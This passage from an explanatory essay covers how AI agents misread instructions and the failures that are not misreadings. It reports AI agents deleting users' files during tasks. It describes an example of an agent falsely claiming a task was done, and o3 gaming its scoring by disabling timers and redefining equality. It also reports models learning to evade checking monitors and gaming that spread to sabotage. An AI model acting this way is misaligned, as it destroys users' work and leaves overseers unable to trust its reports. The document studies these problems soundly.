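|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 | Stacking blocks | 19% | 27% | 25% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 22% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 | Planetary rovers | 52% | 37% | 5% | 34% |

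Asking questions improved results with the blocks but worsened Qwen3.5's results with the rovers. In all four rows, the models added false goals more often after asking. The simulated person sometimes gave wrong information, such as that there were no goals beyond those listed, apparently because it didn't account for the other model being unable to see its list. At other times it recited all the goals, which made the puzzle trivial. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well models reason from a real person's answers, but it shows that a learner that believes every answer can do worse by asking.

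### Acting first and inviting a correction

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a teacher wants is to do something they can quickly change. Suppose the manager will notice any mistake and can correct it with a total loss of k, including any harm done in the meantime. Acting first then loses (1 − p) × k on average, while asking always loses c. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, asking is better only if k is more than 2, twice what the finished task is worth. The agent should just move a calendar entry if the manager can drag it back in a second. REVOIR also often found no benefit in asking first in tests where simulated users could easily correct its answers.

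An agent can often act in ways that make its mistakes easier to correct. It can hold a new slot provisionally, save the message to Sam as a draft, or move files to a folder instead of deleting them. It can also state its assumption at the top of its reply, where the manager will see it. A draft can also reveal mistakes that the agent would not have thought to ask about, such as a meeting on a day when the manager is travelling.

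All this depends on the manager noticing. Suppose an unnoticed mistake costs 9, as in the second case of the asking rule, and correcting a noticed one costs 0.5. If the manager notices 90% of mistakes, the average loss from acting first is:

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.145

This is less than the 0.2 lost by asking a question. (An unnoticed mistake counts as 10 because the manager also loses the 1 that success was worth.) If the manager notices only 80% of mistakes, the loss rises to 0.24, and the agent should ask.

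Asking questions can make people less watchful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found in an experiment that people who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood, spent less time checking the model's response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave a mistake uncorrected if it concerned something the model had asked about. So an agent that has asked which Sam to write to should still show the manager the address before sending the message.

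## Failures that are not misreadings

An agent can know exactly which Sam the manager meant and still send the message to the wrong address. Better interpretation wouldn't prevent this. To see how many failures misinterpretation causes, we need to separate it from other causes that can have the same result.

The table illustrates four causes of failure with the request to move Friday's meeting with Sam. In each case, the manager wanted to move the check-in with Sam Lee.

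| Cause | What the agent does | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instruction | Moves the budget review with Samira Ortiz | A better inference about the goal, or a question |
| A false belief about the world | Writes to an address that Lee no longer uses | Checking the address |
| Carelessness in execution | Moves every future check-in instead of one | Looking over the change before saving it |
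| Understanding the instruction but acting otherwise | Reports that it told Lee when it didn't, because its training rewarded tasks that looked finished | Training that rewards what the manager wanted |

One way to tell a misreading from other failures is to ask whether the agent would have done better if it had known exactly what the teacher wanted. The kinds of failure can overlap. For example, an agent might skip a check because its training rewarded speed, which is partly carelessness and partly pursuing something other than what the teacher wanted.

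Researchers rarely count these causes separately. In the website tests by Li, Cao and colleagues, for example, failed attempts at what users had asked for could have resulted from misread details, false beliefs or slips. News reports sometimes give more detail about a single failure, and two incidents from 2026 show how much we can learn from them.

### The deleted project files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. It completed most of its tasks, but one, rebuilding a testing environment, went wrong.

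The fullest account comes from Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but link to another place on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the script followed these links and deleted files in the live project, while leaving the links themselves in place. The log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The rest included the folder that held the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

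Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." Antipov's more detailed account doesn't mention this instruction. If the developer did write it, it was clear, and nothing suggests that the agent misread it. Deleting an old copy is a reasonable way to start replacing it. The agent's mistake seems to have been believing that everything it could reach through that folder was part of the copy. Understanding the instruction better would not have changed its plan, because as far as it could tell, the plan didn't touch the original.

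Carelessness probably contributed. A cautious programmer would have had the script list the files before deleting them, and a list several times longer than the copy would have looked wrong. Once running, the script removed about 470 live files a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, which is the danger Wiener warned about in machines. The agent did tell the developer *'I broke something'*, which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline, but by then the script had finished.

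All of this comes from one developer's post, which the developer has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

### The professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that he came back to a message from Claude admitting it had deleted files, including the final syllabus for his current course and his 2023 lecture notes on constitutional law. Claude had found one incorrect page reference but had not made the edits he wanted.

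Claude reported the loss before Baude had noticed it, according to 新浪网's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Claude wrote that it had not tried to repair anything, and asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox himself or wanted Claude to try. He recovered them all from there.

Nobody has established why the deletion happened. Cross points out that the model and the software that connected it to Baude's files are not public, and lists a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools and overly broad permissions as possibilities. A misreading seems unlikely, since it is hard to read "update the page numbers" in a way that involves deleting a syllabus. Claude may have mistaken the files for temporary ones it had made, or written a deletion command that matched more files than it intended. Choosing between these explanations would require a record of the commands it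 ran.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's explanation, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." This confession is evidence of carelessness only if Claude would have been less likely to write it after a different kind of failure. In the same message, Claude told Baude he was right to be angry, and a language model apologising to an angry user might well call itself careless whatever the cause of the failure.

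Some precautions work even when the cause is unknown. Cross recommends giving an agent write access only to the files its task requires, and keeping backups where it can't reach them. Baude's files survived because Dropbox kept earlier versions. If Claude could have changed only the old lecture notes, the syllabus would have been safe whether the cause was a misreading, a false belief or a careless command.

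### The genie that knows

Neither incident gives any sign that the agent knew its teacher would object and went ahead anyway. Writers on AI safety worried about that possibility long before there were systems to test.

In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a device that can make almost any specified outcome happen. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it. A gas main explodes and throws her body through the air, which satisfies the wish. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the standards its user does. The device has no mind and can't understand anything. Yudkowsky later added a note objecting to readers who took the essay as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand people.

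In his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger accepted that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous could probably work out what its programmers had meant. But its programmers have to give it goals earlier, when it is much less capable. If they get those goals wrong, the system may later understand their mistake, but correcting it won't be among its goals. Telling the early system to "do what we mean" doesn't solve this, because the system can't yet understand that instruction, and somebody still has to build it to act on the instruction once it does.

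Contraception is a partial analogy. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they still choose to prevent pregnancy. Learning why they have a desire doesn't oblige them to pursue the result it evolved for.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought this picture was incoherent. He criticised it in 2012 and again in a 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which discusses a machine that is told to make people happy and forces them all onto a drip of a pleasure chemical. Because the machine is supposed to be brilliant, it knows that people are begging it to stop, that its plan conflicts with almost everything anyone has ever meant by happiness, and that the conflict comes from an error in its own programming. To carry on, it has to treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that its reasoning is fallible. Loosemore argued that a machine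 with this defect would make similar mistakes about everything else, so it would never become intelligent enough to be a threat. He also thought that a sensible design would let a very large number of weak constraints shape each decision, so that no single statement of a goal could override the rest of what the machine knew.

His argument is strong against a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which has to use its general knowledge to work out what that involves. Such a machine would be making an intellectual error if it chose the drip. But a machine whose goal is to maximise a number that its programmers meant as a measure of happiness makes no error when it chooses the drip. Its model of the world can include the facts that the number is a bad measure and that its programmers would be horrified, but neither fact lowers the number.

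So the disagreement is largely about design. The Lavaland robot that treats its written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants uses its understanding roughly as Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to. The literal robot doesn't, and getting better at predicting Alice's opinions would not keep it out of the lava.

### Whether language models changed the argument

Language models seem to have learned a great deal about what people mean before anyone gave them dangerous goals. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people somewhat less worried.

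Barnett claimed that earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to produce a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, in a form that people can inspect and use. He did not claim that they had expected AI to misunderstand people. He thought that by 2023 GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement. If someone asks a language model whether the explosion in Yudkowsky's story grants the wish to save the mother, it will answer no, even if nobody has listed the ways a rescue can go wrong. Developers can also use such judgements to train other systems, which they can't do with knowledge that only a genie can access. Barnett didn't think this solved the whole problem, since a system still has to be made to pursue the goals the function describes. But he argued that if one part of the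 problem turned out to be much easier than expected, people who had worried about that part should say so and adjust their views.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. He said that MIRI's concern had always been getting human values into a system's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. On this view, GPT-4's good judgement was no surprise. Any sufficiently capable system would learn what people approve of because that helps it predict them, and a system would need the same knowledge to deceive them.

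Both could be right, because a usable judge of outcomes is different from both private understanding and a motive. Whether such a judge stays reliable when another system is trained to score well with it matters more now than who predicted what in 2007. A judge may be right about nearly all ordinary cases, but training favors whatever scores well, including unusual outcomes that the judge wrongly rates highly.

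MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless example. A reward model used at OpenAI gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, and several became fixated on creatures. It is very unlikely that any of these models had inferred that users wanted to read about goblins.

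### Models that gamed their tasks

Better evidence about understanding and motivation comes from tests in which a model cheats and then answers questions about the cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so it appeared to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant in the programming language so that every comparison with the right answer would be true.

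o3 cheated this way in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, where o3 could see all of the scoring code. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks could also earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating this way.

METR asked o3 10 times whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that what it had done was in line with the user's intentions, so a few of these cases may have been misreadings. Models tend to find ambiguity even in clear questions when asked to look for it, and they might find faults in their own conduct in the same way, but o3's favorable answers show that it didn't do so every time it was asked.

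METR also tried stating the user's intention in advance, because an answer given afterwards doesn't prove that a model had that intention in mind while it was working. It ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3 planned to cheat. According to MIRI's figures, o3 did so in 80% of runs (16 of 20) with the original prompt and in 95% (19 of 20) when the prompt told it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

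METR thinks o3's training is a more likely cause than a misreading of the situation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and METR's tests probably resembled the exercises on which o3 had learned to get high scores more than they resembled the conversations in which it had learned to follow instructions. The model may instead have treated the tests as puzzles in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, and METR accepts that its story about scientists was contrived enough for the model to see through. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the prompts that explicitly ruled out loopholes.

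o3 is an old model now, but the gap has not closed. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often judged conduct harmful when asked about it separately but engaged in it during a test.

Work at Anthropic suggests that a model's understanding of an instruction also affects what it learns from cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that learned to game its coding exercises also behaved badly in unrelated settings, including by sabotaging work. When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that gaming the exercises was acceptable, it gamed them just as much, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The actions in training were much the same in both cases, but they went against the instructions only in the first.

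### What better interpretation can change

A small calculation shows when a better grasp of the teacher's goal would stop this kind of cheating. Suppose an agent can do a task honestly, for an expected score of 0.6, or alter the tests, for a score of 1. It is 99% sure that the user wants honest work, in which case altering the tests is worth −1 to the user. There is a 1% chance that the user wants a high score by any means, in which case it is worth 1. Honest work is worth 0.6 to the user either way. The expected value to the user of altering the tests is:

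0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.98

An agent that cares only about its score will alter the tests even if it is certain that the user would object, while an agent that acts on what it infers the user wants will do the work honestly.

Real systems probably lie somewhere between these two. Suppose an agent gives the user's goal a weight of w and its score a weight of 1 − w. Altering the tests is then worth:

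w × (−0.98) + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − 1.98w

This is less than 0.6 only if w is above about 0.20. If the agent gave each kind of user a probability of 50%, w would have to be above 0.40. So better interpretation helps an agent that already gives the user's goal some weight. But for an agent that is 99% sure, removing the last doubt lowers the required weight only from 0.202 to 0.200, and its choice depends almost entirely on w, which comes from training.

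Developers' published rules ask models to follow the intention behind an instruction, but a model must be trained to act on such a rule as well as understand it. METR discusses an obvious training method, which is close to the use Barnett had in mind for a good judge. One model checks whether another's work is what the user intended, and training penalises the work if it isn't. METR warns that this method rewards undetected cheating as much as honest work, and points to evidence that, under strong enough pressure, models learn to get past the model that checks their work.

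METR suggests instead that when the monitor finds a model exploiting a fault in the scoring code, developers could repair the fault and leave the model unpunished. Training would then stop rewarding the exploit without teaching the model to hide it. This takes more work, and someone must be able to recognise the exploit. METR expects that to become harder as models improve, because telling a clever solution from a cheat can already require expert knowledge of the task.
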